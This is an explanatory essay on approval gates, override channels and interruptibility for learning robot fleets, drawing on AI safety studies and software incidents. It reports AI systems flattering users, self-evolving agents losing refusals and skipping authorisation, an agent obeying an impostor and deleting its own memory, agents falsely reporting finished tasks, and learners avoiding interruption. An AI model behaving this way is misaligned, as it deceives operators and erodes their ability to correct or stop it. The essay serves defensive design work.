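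OpenAI gave its A/B test results too much weight. The tests look partly at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had introduced the same kind of feedback as a reward, so OpenAI was partly testing for what it had trained the model to do, which was to please users. Zhu and Wang's rule that evidence must come from a source the candidate does not control would not have caught this, because the model had learned what users liked without controlling them. The testers' impressions were more informative because they didn't depend on the same feedback.

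OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched the early results over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The first users therefore had some form of the update for about five days.

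A change to the system prompt is also an update. OpenAI made this one within hours, so it almost certainly didn't have the usual review, but making it was still right. The operator of a robot fleet would also need a way to make quick changes without the usual review, such as a speed limit that supervisors can impose while they prepare a rollback. The operator would need to act sooner than OpenAI did, because if all 1,000 robots ran a bad update for four days, they would do 96,000 hours of work with it.

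After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to tell users about subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This is a problem for any approval process that passes small changes with little review to save time for large ones, because someone has to judge the size of a change before seeing its effects.

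### Updates every two hours

Some companies retrain far more often. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it improved Tab, a feature that suggests the user's next edit. The company releases a version of the model, records which suggestions people accept or reject, trains on the results and releases the next version. Releasing a version and collecting the data took an hour and a half to two hours. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

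This is close to a system that learns in use, although the learning still happens on the company's computers and each version is fixed until the next one replaces it. A person can hardly study every candidate at this pace. A company on a two-hour cycle could release 150 versions in the twelve and a half days that the warehouse team needed to test one update for a rare fault.

The comparison is a little unfair to Cursor, because it has so many users. A fault that makes people reject a suggestion immediately will show up in the data within minutes, whereas 10 robots may take days to drop a carton. But having many users doesn't help much with faults that take time to appear. If somebody finds a security hole in a suggestion three months later, the user will already have accepted the suggestion and the model will have been rewarded for it. A robot trial of any size would have similar trouble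 detecting a grip that slowly wears out the robots' joints.

### Gates that nothing pushes against

In all of these cases, the software did nothing to get past the gate. The retrained version of Fibresolve could not install itself in a hospital, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o did anything to stay in service. Even so, OpenAI did not fully restore the earlier model until about Tuesday, although it had a stored copy, controlled its own computers and had plenty of evidence by Sunday.

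Under these easy conditions, people keep unapproved changes out fairly well but are worse at judging the changes they let in. Their success at keeping changes out may not carry over to the robot fleet. The FDA can rely on paperwork because a new version of a locked device stays on the manufacturer's computers until somebody releases it, whereas the fleet's planning software can write a script directly onto a robot.

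## Can the approval step catch everything the system learns?

The update gate can only stop changes that reach it, and the notes and scripts that the fleet's planning software writes may bypass it. Even if every change reaches the gate, someone has to judge each one, and both testing and mathematical proof have limits.

### Learning with frozen weights

Memory affects a model with frozen weights by changing its input. Before each task, an agent's software fetches notes from earlier tasks and gives them to the model along with its instructions. New tools change what the agent can do. A workflow is the order in which the software calls the model and combines its answers, so a new workflow changes which answer the software uses.

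In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software repair tasks and stored the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. Without the stored strategies it had refused 99.4% of such requests, but with them it refused only 54.4%. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%.

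The researchers also followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. An operator who inspected it at round 50 would have had no reason to worry. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers used only 10 test questions at each check.

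The workflow experiment is perhaps the hardest case for an approver. Over 20 rounds, software tried different workflows for coding tasks, and the best one had the model write three answers independently and then choose among them. Most reviewers would probably approve this workflow because it looks harmless, but refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and when someone asked for harmful code, the more detailed answer could also be the more harmful one.

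For tools, the researchers gave agents a harmless task that might lead them to write a tool, then a similar task with a hidden security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment shows that an approval step should inspect the tools agents write, though it doesn't show that the agents had become worse over time.

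Letting agents remember only harmless work may not prevent these problems. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models whose weights stayed frozen. After storing experience from harmless tasks alone, every model carried out more harmful requests on all three tests. On a web-browsing test, for example, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

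To check whether longer inputs were simply confusing the models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, almost the same as before it had any memories, so the content of the memories seems to be responsible. Their explanation is that the memories describe how to get things done and contain little about when to stop. Storing examples of refusals as well made the agents safer, but they then also refused some harmless tasks.

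The robots' notes could have the same effect. A thousand notes about successful deliveries may contain nothing about waiting for a person to move out of the way. A supervisor who read any one of these notes would approve it, because the harm would come from their combined effect.

### Checking a lesson when the system uses it

A lesson can also be safe where the system learned it but dangerous elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, concludes that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than intended. For example, a note that says "the left aisle is clear, so take it at full speed" may be right for the night shift but dangerous at nine in the morning. Passing a check shows only that an update met the controls in place at the time. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem,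 in which a stored procedure becomes wrong because its surroundings have changed. The approval step has nothing to inspect in that case because nobody has made an update.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind in a simulated personal assistant. The assistant first did ordinary tasks and could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then blocked further changes and gave new tasks to both the assistant and a copy that had never changed itself. In one case, the assistant had written a tool that hid private details only when asked to, instead of by default.

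The assistants that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged assistants, but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests while the unchanged assistants failed none. That contrast overstates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged assistant would pass and the changed one would fail. The difference across all the tests they tried during the search is smaller but more believable. The changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%), and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%).

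If lessons can become dangerous through reuse, the operator should check them again when the system reuses them. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save procedures, called skills, for later tasks. The agents worked through sequences of 21 tasks, nine of which were written by an attacker. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of those combinations later did harm during harmless tasks in a new session.

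The researchers then added a check when an agent wrote a skill and another when it retrieved one. For one agent, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%. That is a large improvement, but the checks were still far from catching everything.

These checks have to be largely automatic because the robots write so many notes. If each of the 1,000 robots writes 20 notes a day and a person needs 30 seconds to read one, reading them all takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Reading notes one at a time is also a poor way to notice a problem with the notes as a whole.

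### How many tests are enough?

Testing the whole system after each change avoids some of these problems, because the tester doesn't need to know which note or script causes a fault. But rare faults take a lot of testing to find, as in the trial of the tilt script.

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that a new version fails less than once in every 1,000 times it passes a person. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent passes without a failure would be 0.999^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 2,995. The company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

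A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be far too high. If each robot passes a person 50 times a day, the fleet makes 50,000 passes a day, and 50 of them would fail. To show that there will be fewer than one failure a day, the company would need about 150,000 passes without a failure. Ten test robots make 500 passes a day, so this would take them 300 days. Simulation is faster, but the result depends on how well the simulated people behave like real ones.

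The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same simulated crossing 3,000 times with the same simulated person is closer to one trial than to 3,000. AI models sometimes behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The count also applies to only one version of the system, so the robots can't keep learning during the trials.

The more updates a system proposes, the more likely it is that a faulty one will be approved by luck, even without any deception. Suppose that over a year the planning software produces 20 candidates that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in any given trial. Each has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through.

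### Small losses that add up

Test results vary a little from one run to the next, so a gate usually has to tolerate a small apparent loss to avoid rejecting many good updates. Suppose the company approves a candidate if its safety score is at least 99% of the previous version's. If each update loses 1%, every update will pass, but after 50 of them the robots will have 0.99^50, or 60.5%, of their original score.

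Small losses in quality can add up when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one, a problem medical statisticians call bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses patients. Each new version was slightly worse on one of two accuracy measures and improved by half as much on the other. When the approval step compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

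Comparing every candidate with the original version prevents this, because no approved version can then score below 99% of the original. The FDA gets similar protection by making some manufacturers compare new devices with an older device as it was before any changes under that device's plan. But with a fixed baseline, a new version can lose all the improvements made since the original and still be approved. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better, and comparing them with the original did about as badly as approving everything.

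The proposed remedy is to compare each candidate version with every version approved so far. If the robots' score rises from 90 to 97 and the next 50 updates then lose as much as the approval step allows, the final score will be below 97 by only the loss allowed for a single update.

| Compare each candidate with | Lowest score after 50 updates |
|---|---|
| The previous version | 58.7 |
| The original version | 89.1 |
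| Every version approved so far | 96.0 |

In the simulations, this stricter rule didn't greatly reduce the number of good updates approved. But Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same, while conditions in a warehouse change. A score from two years ago may reflect lighter cartons and emptier aisles, so the company should keep the old versions and retest them under today's conditions.

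Even then, the comparison protects only what the score measures. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent that kept revising its rule for reading numbers in documents. It first learned to keep units, as in "10 mg", then to leave them out when the question already stated them, and later changed the rule again for currencies. Each edit was reasonable, but the agent couldn't see the evidence behind the earlier ones, so the rule kept shifting towards the latest case. A gate could catch this by rerunning the old cases, if someone has saved them.

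### Does further training weaken acceptance of oversight?

Some developers hope to train a system to accept correction and shutdown. Even if they succeed, that acceptance may not survive the next round of training.

The approval step may miss some of what the system learns. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they invented, and every one became less safe, even when the researchers found nothing explicitly harmful in the training data. In two models they followed through 200 steps of this training, safety declined gradually throughout. After training itself, a computer-use agent no longer refused harmful instructions it had previously refused, and no longer avoided phishing websites. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

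Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on chosen examples, can do similar damage. Das and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and a 2026 finding that training a model to be more helpful can make it careless with private information. Shao and colleagues also discuss emergent misalignment, a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it behave badly in areas unrelated to code. A gate that tested only the skill the developer meant to change would miss this behavior.

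These studies mostly measured whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they accept being stopped. Acceptance of being stopped might be more durable than refusal. But both are behaviors that training put into the weights, and nothing in ordinary training for speed or accuracy protects either one, so it would be rash to assume without checking that acceptance of oversight lasts.

*SEABench* provides some closer evidence from tests in which the weights were frozen. One of its four kinds of failure was an assistant becoming more willing to act without confirmation or authorisation. Das and colleagues found this in 45% of the relevant tests, which they had again selected for failures. Typically, the assistant had treated a lesson about urgency or completeness as permission to skip a step. A robot that normally asks a supervisor before moving a fallen pallet could likewise stop asking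 after it stores the note "the supervisor always says yes".

The company should therefore test whether the robots accept oversight after every change to their weights or memory, because each result covers only the version tested. It can refuse the robots' requests, interrupt their work and order them to stop, then compare their responses with those of earlier versions. These tests have the same limits as other tests, so a robot that disobeys an average of one stop order in 2,000 could still obey 3,000 in a row.

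### Why there is no perfect checker

Testing always leaves some doubt, so a program that reads each update and proves whether it is safe would be better. However, computer scientists have proved that no program can do this for all software.

Turing showed that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this result in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that nobody can build a general method for containing a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human.

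Their proof also applies to the warehouse. Suppose the company had a perfect checker, which could read any script and correctly determine whether it will ever disable a robot's stop radio. Take any program that might run forever, and write a script that first runs this program, sealed off from everything else, and then disables the radio. The script disables the radio only if the program finishes, so we could use the checker's answer to determine whether the program finishes. A checker that worked for every script would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

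Rice's theorem generalises this to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. An operator would like to check properties such as "never interferes with the override", but the same limit applies to checking them for programs in general.

This result rules out a single method that can check every program, but a particular program may still be easy to check. If the tilt script has 12 lines and only moves an arm, a competent engineer can read it quickly. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that they can verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, says that the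 proof doesn't rule out practical work on safety.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way couldn't help with problems like epidemics and poverty. That may be right, but the halting problem doesn't show what people would have to give up by restricting the system.

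### Rejecting whatever the gate cannot verify

The proof also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment, which requires a control that blocks a program when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. An update gate doesn't have to meet the second requirement. It can approve an update if it finds a proof of safety within, say, an hour, and reject everything else, so it never has to solve the halting problem. If the proofs are sound and cover the right property, no unsafe update gets through.

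I think this reply succeeds as logic, but the gate will reject many good updates.

Suppose the planning software proposes 100 updates a month, 90 good and 10 bad, and the gate can prove that 30 of the good ones are safe. It blocks all 10 bad updates, but also 60 good ones. The updates that pass will mostly be simple, such as a lower speed limit or a short script. New weights will almost never pass, because nobody knows how to prove what a large neural network will do around people in every situation. But the company bought learning robots largely so that they could improve things like their grip, and those improvements are in the weights. Managers will want exceptions, and for each one they will have to rely on testing again.

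Yampolskiy would object to any such compromise for the most capable systems, because he thinks partial safety is worthless when one mistake could end humanity. But people already accept partial safety from forklifts, and could accept it from parcel robots too.

The company can reduce the work needed for approval by requiring the gate to prove less. Proving that new grip weights will never drop a carton is not feasible. It is much easier to prove that the software running those weights can only send commands to the arm, within fixed limits on speed and force, and cannot write to the files that contain the gate. The new grip may still be bad, and the company will have to find that out by testing. But if the proof holds, a bad grip can't stop the operator from rolling it back.

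## What if the connection fails or someone else uses it?

An operator can roll back a bad grip only if the command reaches the robots. The command also has to come from the operator, because a thief who can roll back the fleet can probably also stop it or install something on it. These requirements conflict because making the command easier to deliver often makes it easier to misuse, and every extra check is one more thing that can fail in an emergency.

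### What a machine should do without contact

The simplest rule for a machine that loses contact is to stop. This suits a slow robot with a light load, but an aeroplane that stopped in the air would fall. A ventilator that switched itself off whenever the hospital's network failed could kill the patient. An insulin pump might do better to continue with a fixed dose that a doctor chose in advance. The designer has to work out what is safe for each machine and program it to do that without help.

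The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) gave air traffic controllers rules for drones that lose their connection, which the agency later moved into its standing orders. A drone has an uplink, which carries the pilot's commands, and a downlink, which reports what the aircraft is doing. The FAA treats the failure of either one as a lost link. This makes sense because a pilot who can send commands but can't see their effect is like Wiener's patient with ataxia.

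A drone that loses its link follows a procedure stored on board, and many drones also broadcast the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers to the lost link. The procedure must include at least a route, altitudes, points to circle, and places to end the flight deliberately. Doing so is the nearest thing a drone has to a kill switch, and the FAA reserves it for aircraft that nobody can recover.

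Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues describe similar plans for large cargo drones that would share the sky with airliners in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*. It is hard to say exactly when a link is lost, because it may fade in and out first. A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization therefore has the drone wait before declaring the link lost, for 30 seconds if it is within 30 nautical miles of its departure or arrival airport and for four minutes elsewhere. At 450 km/h, it would fly nearly 4 km during the shorter wait and 30 km during the longer one.

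The drone then generally continues along its planned route for a set period. Under US guidance from 2023, an arriving drone should complete the route that controllers last cleared it to fly, follow the published approach and land. Controllers can't give the drone instructions, so they need to know where it will go in order to move other aircraft out of its way.

A robot that loses contact should do something simple and predictable. It could put down its crate, move clear of the fire exit and stop, using a fixed routine that the learning software cannot edit. It should also stop learning, even if the operator has approved some small changes in advance, such as notes that make it go slower, because nobody can withdraw a bad note until contact returns.

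Reconnecting needs a procedure too. Sakakeeny and colleagues treat it as a separate stage, in which the pilot and controllers agree how the drone will return to normal flight. A robot should also report its position and version, and collect any orders it missed, before it goes back to work. Anyone with a radio jammer can cut the link, so the lost-link routine has to be safe even if an attacker chooses when it starts.

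### One channel to every machine

A link that can correct 1,000 robots at once can also break them all. CrowdStrike, a security company, accidentally caused a similar failure on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released one of these files for Windows at 04:09 UTC. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems then kept crashing and restarting.

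CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature the company added in February, whose definition listed 21 inputs although the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first few files accepted any value for the 21st. The July file was the first to require a particular value there. The program tried to read it past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had passed the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

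CrowdStrike had an update gate, but the gate contained the same error as the file it was checking. The company was also less strict with these files than with its programs. Each new version of the Windows program went through Microsoft's certification tests, whereas the files counted as "configuration data" and could be released between versions. A note in a robot's memory is configuration data in much the same sense. CrowdStrike's earlier files had worked well, but that didn't show the new one would, because it used an input that none of them had used.

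A trial on a few machines would very likely have caught this fault. The crash came the next time Windows sent the program a certain kind of routine message, so finding it wouldn't have taken twelve and a half days, as it did for the tilt script. CrowdStrike now sends such files to one group of computers at a time, with a wait between groups, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

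A bad update can also prevent a computer from receiving the fix, since a computer that crashes every time it starts may not stay up long enough to download it. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. The robots should therefore keep a copy of their last working version, along with a small separate program that restores it if the new one repeatedly fails to start.

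SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a network-monitoring program that many US federal agencies used. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, reports that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service began breaking into the company's network in September 2019 and did a dry run with test code. From February 2020, it hid code in a file that later went out with official Orion updates, giving the intruders remote access to customers' computers.

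Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the intruders then chose which of them to target. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* puts the number of federal agencies at nine, and SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of its customers. The security firm FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the intruders first inserted the hidden code.

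Signatures gave no protection because the intruders altered the software while SolarWinds' computers were assembling it, and the company's normal process then signed and distributed the result, as BTW Media explains. The signature correctly showed that the package came from SolarWinds. Requiring three signatures would not have helped if three people had signed the same altered package. A better defence is to have a second team assemble the package from the approved source code on separate computers and compare the hashes. This would work for the tilt script but would be harder for the grip weights, because repeating the training on a different computer seldom produces exactly the same numbers.

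A customer could have avoided the CrowdStrike crash by waiting a day before installing any update, but avoiding the Orion updates would have required waiting nine months. Waiting also delays security fixes, so it makes more sense for some updates than for others.

### Buses that their maker can reach

Sometimes an outsider has access because it is built into the product. To find out whether this was true of its electric buses, Ruter, Oslo's regional public transport authority, drove two of them inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL (EMTA, *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo*, 2025).

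Fortune (2025) reported that Yutong had access to its bus's control systems for software updates and diagnostics, while the VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Nobody could drive the Yutong bus remotely, and its cameras had no internet connection, but Yutong could reach the controls for the battery and power supply over the mobile network. Ruter, which had more than 100 Yutong buses, concluded that the maker could in theory stop them or make them inoperable, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese-Made Buses Can be Halted Remotely*.

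Yutong disagreed, calling remote control "technically impossible" in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It says that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the control of the vehicle. Ruter had found a possibility and didn't accuse Yutong of ever stopping a bus, so both sides may be describing the same equipment fairly honestly. Ruter's concern still seems reasonable, if only because a maker that has an update channel could start using it without asking permission.

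In response, Ruter planned firewalls to keep control local, stricter rules for future purchases, and a delay on incoming signals so that it could inspect the manufacturer's updates before they reached a bus. *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (Schaal, 2025) reports Ruter's view that today's buses have roughly the same functions as a 2016 passenger car, and that the risk will increase as driver assistance and autonomous systems spread.

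The older VDL bus avoids the risk, but somebody has to visit it to change its software. If the warehouse company bought robots like that and each visit took 15 minutes, each fleet update would take 250 hours of work. Most companies would rather have the link. They should at least find out whether the robots' manufacturer also has one, since securing the override is of limited use if the maintenance channel is left open.

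### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Nvidia makes many of the chips that companies use to train and run AI. US law restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China, and smugglers have tried to evade the restrictions, so some American policymakers have proposed chips that report their location or that someone could disable remotely. China was worried about such features too. Its regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over possible tracking features in the company's H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

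Nvidia answered both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips have such controls and argues that they never should. Its main objection is that a kill switch in every chip would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so someone with a stolen key could do a great deal of damage. The post also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access made people trust it less.

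Nvidia rejects the comparison with phones that owners can find or wipe remotely. Those features are optional software that the owner controls, whereas the owner couldn't remove a switch built into the hardware.

Nvidia's point about a single weakness is strong, and the CrowdStrike crash and the SolarWinds attack both support it. But Nvidia defends ordinary software updates, and CrowdStrike's crash came through one, so an update channel can disable a machine as thoroughly as a kill switch can. It matters more who holds the keys and whether the owner can close the channel. Nvidia's argument is therefore strong against a hidden switch that a foreign government controls, but much weaker against an override that a warehouse company installs on its own robots. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since customers abroad may avoid chips that the US government can turn off.

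The Chip Security Act, the proposal that has got furthest in Congress, is about locating chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the bill would require chipmakers to report suspected smuggling and the Commerce Department to have chips' locations verified. ZDNet Korea adds that the committee's bill would not force makers to build in location tracking or remote disabling, and would accept some existing security practices instead. But the bill would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, which could reopen the question of whether to mandate these features.

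By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act and two other measures on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared all three for the final bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

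### An agent that obeyed a stranger

An AI agent that takes orders in ordinary language may obey anyone who asks in the right way, so an attacker may not need to break into a company's network as the SolarWinds intruders did. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and they took instructions through the chat service Discord.

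An agent called Ash belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another person changed their display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. In their existing channel, Ash checked the account's permanent ID, which had not changed with the name, and refused. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There, Ash accepted the impostor as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages.

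The impostor got Ash to delete the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its description of its own character, and to reassign administrative access. Ash also did not resist an order to shut down. According to the paper's summary, it complied, though a caption describes it only as starting to prepare the shutdown. Ash might well have got full marks in a test of whether an agent accepts being switched off, but its behaviour was not corrigible, because it obeyed a stranger rather than its operator.

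In another experiment, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a shared set of rules, stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added a "holiday" on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and Ash tried to do it. In a separate experiment, a researcher complained so persistently about a real breach of privacy that Ash agreed to leave the server. Chris, Ash's owner, then told Ash that the server was Ash's own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash agreed at once to stay. The owner's override worked, but Ash had already spent an hour giving in to someone else.

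Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples of failure in early software, so their results don't show how often agents obey impostors. They suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not necessarily elsewhere. On a robot, it would be safer to have a small program outside the learning software, rather than the agent, check the signature on every stop, pause or update command before the robot acts on it. The sender's display name would then make no difference. Each command would also need a number or time for the robot to check, so that nobody could record a genuine stop command and send it again later.

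### Which protections slow a real stop?

The warehouse company could protect its override in several ways, and some of them would get in the way during a real emergency.

| Protection | What it helps with | Does it slow an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | A link that fails or is jammed | No, if either channel is enough |
| Logs | Misuse that nobody would otherwise notice | Only if the robot waits for the log entry |
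| Local stop buttons | Any failure of the remote link | No, if somebody is there to press one |
| Narrow commands | A thief who wants to do more than stop robots | No |
| Holding signals for inspection | Bad updates | Yes, unless stop commands skip the queue |
| Several key holders | One stolen key or one dishonest employee | Yes, if a stop needs more than one of them |

Suppose the robots have both a warehouse radio link and a mobile phone link, and each fails 1% of the time. If a stop command on either link is enough, the command fails only once in 10,000 attempts. If the robots must receive the command on both links, it fails about once in 50. The company should therefore let either link stop a robot but could require both for an update. The 1-in-10,000 figure holds only if the links fail independently, which they won't if they share a power supply.

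Logs can help people notice misuse sooner, though they don't prevent it. The robot should write the log entry while it is stopping. The log also has to come from something other than the learning software, since some of the agents Shapira and colleagues tested reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

A local button works without any network, and a hacker abroad can't press it, but somebody has to be there to do so. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at Davis station near Boston, where a man fell and became caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A warehouse may be empty at night. In some places, an untrained person shouldn't press the button. Perez points out that stopping a chemical process abruptly can cause the release that the stop is supposed to prevent, so trained operators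 have to shut it down in sequence.

Limiting what a channel can command perhaps gives the most protection for the effort. If a channel can only tell robots to go to their safe state, someone who breaks into it can't install anything or make a robot move faster, but can still stop the whole fleet. The company could limit each command to one warehouse, but a supervisor who needs 20 seconds per command would then take four minutes to stop the robots in all 12 warehouses.

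Requiring several key holders has the clearest drawback. Suppose five people hold keys, and on a given night there is an 80% chance of reaching each of them within 10 minutes. The chance of reaching at least three is 94%, so a stop that needed three would fail about one night in 17. The chance of reaching at least one is 99.97%. Requiring more keys does protect better against theft. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a year, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one is almost 5%, while the chance of getting three is about 1 in 100,000.

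It makes sense to let one person stop the robots but require three to update or restart them. The company then has to accept that a thief with one key could halt the warehouses. This would be expensive, and the robots would stay stopped until three honest keyholders restarted them, but the thief couldn't update them.

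## Does a learning system learn to avoid being interrupted?

Even a stop command sent by the right person and received by the right robot can cause harm later, because the robot may learn from it. If a robot gets less reward whenever a supervisor interrupts it, ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to avoid the places where supervisors interrupt it. This can happen without the robot planning to escape control, because it only needs a record of which actions led to more reward.

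*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, and it gets no reward. If a trip outside takes as long as a round of sorting, the robot averages only 0.5 per trip, so it learns to stay inside.

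The staff shut the robot down only to keep it dry, but in its data, shutdowns are just something that happens outdoors. Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to interrupt a learning system without teaching it anything about the interruptions.

### What counts as safely interruptible

An earlier proposal was to compensate the system for the reward it loses. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the system's own policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. When a supervisor presses the button, the robot switches to an interruption policy, such as "stop" or "back away from the edge", and afterwards returns to its own. Its records then look as if it had decided to stop.

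A system is safely interruptible if it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. Let *V*\* be the future reward that the best policy would earn from the system's present situation without further interruptions, and let *V* be what the system's own policy would earn under the same conditions. The difference *V*\* − *V* must shrink to zero as the system learns, whatever the interruption policy. The robot in the rain fails this test because it would stay indoors even if the shutdowns ended.

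The definition also rules out seeking interruptions. If supervisors always carried a misbehaving robot to its charging point, it might learn to misbehave when its battery was low.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of numbers *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate how much reward will follow if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the robot moves one estimate part of the way towards a new value. In Q-learning, the rule is

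*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, *s*′ is the situation it has reached, and the maximum is over all the actions *a*′ it could take there. The learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves. The discount *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa's rule is almost the same:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

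This time *a*′ is the action the robot actually takes next. An interruption changes that action, so it changes Sarsa's estimate. It doesn't change which action would have been best, so Q-learning's estimate stays the same.

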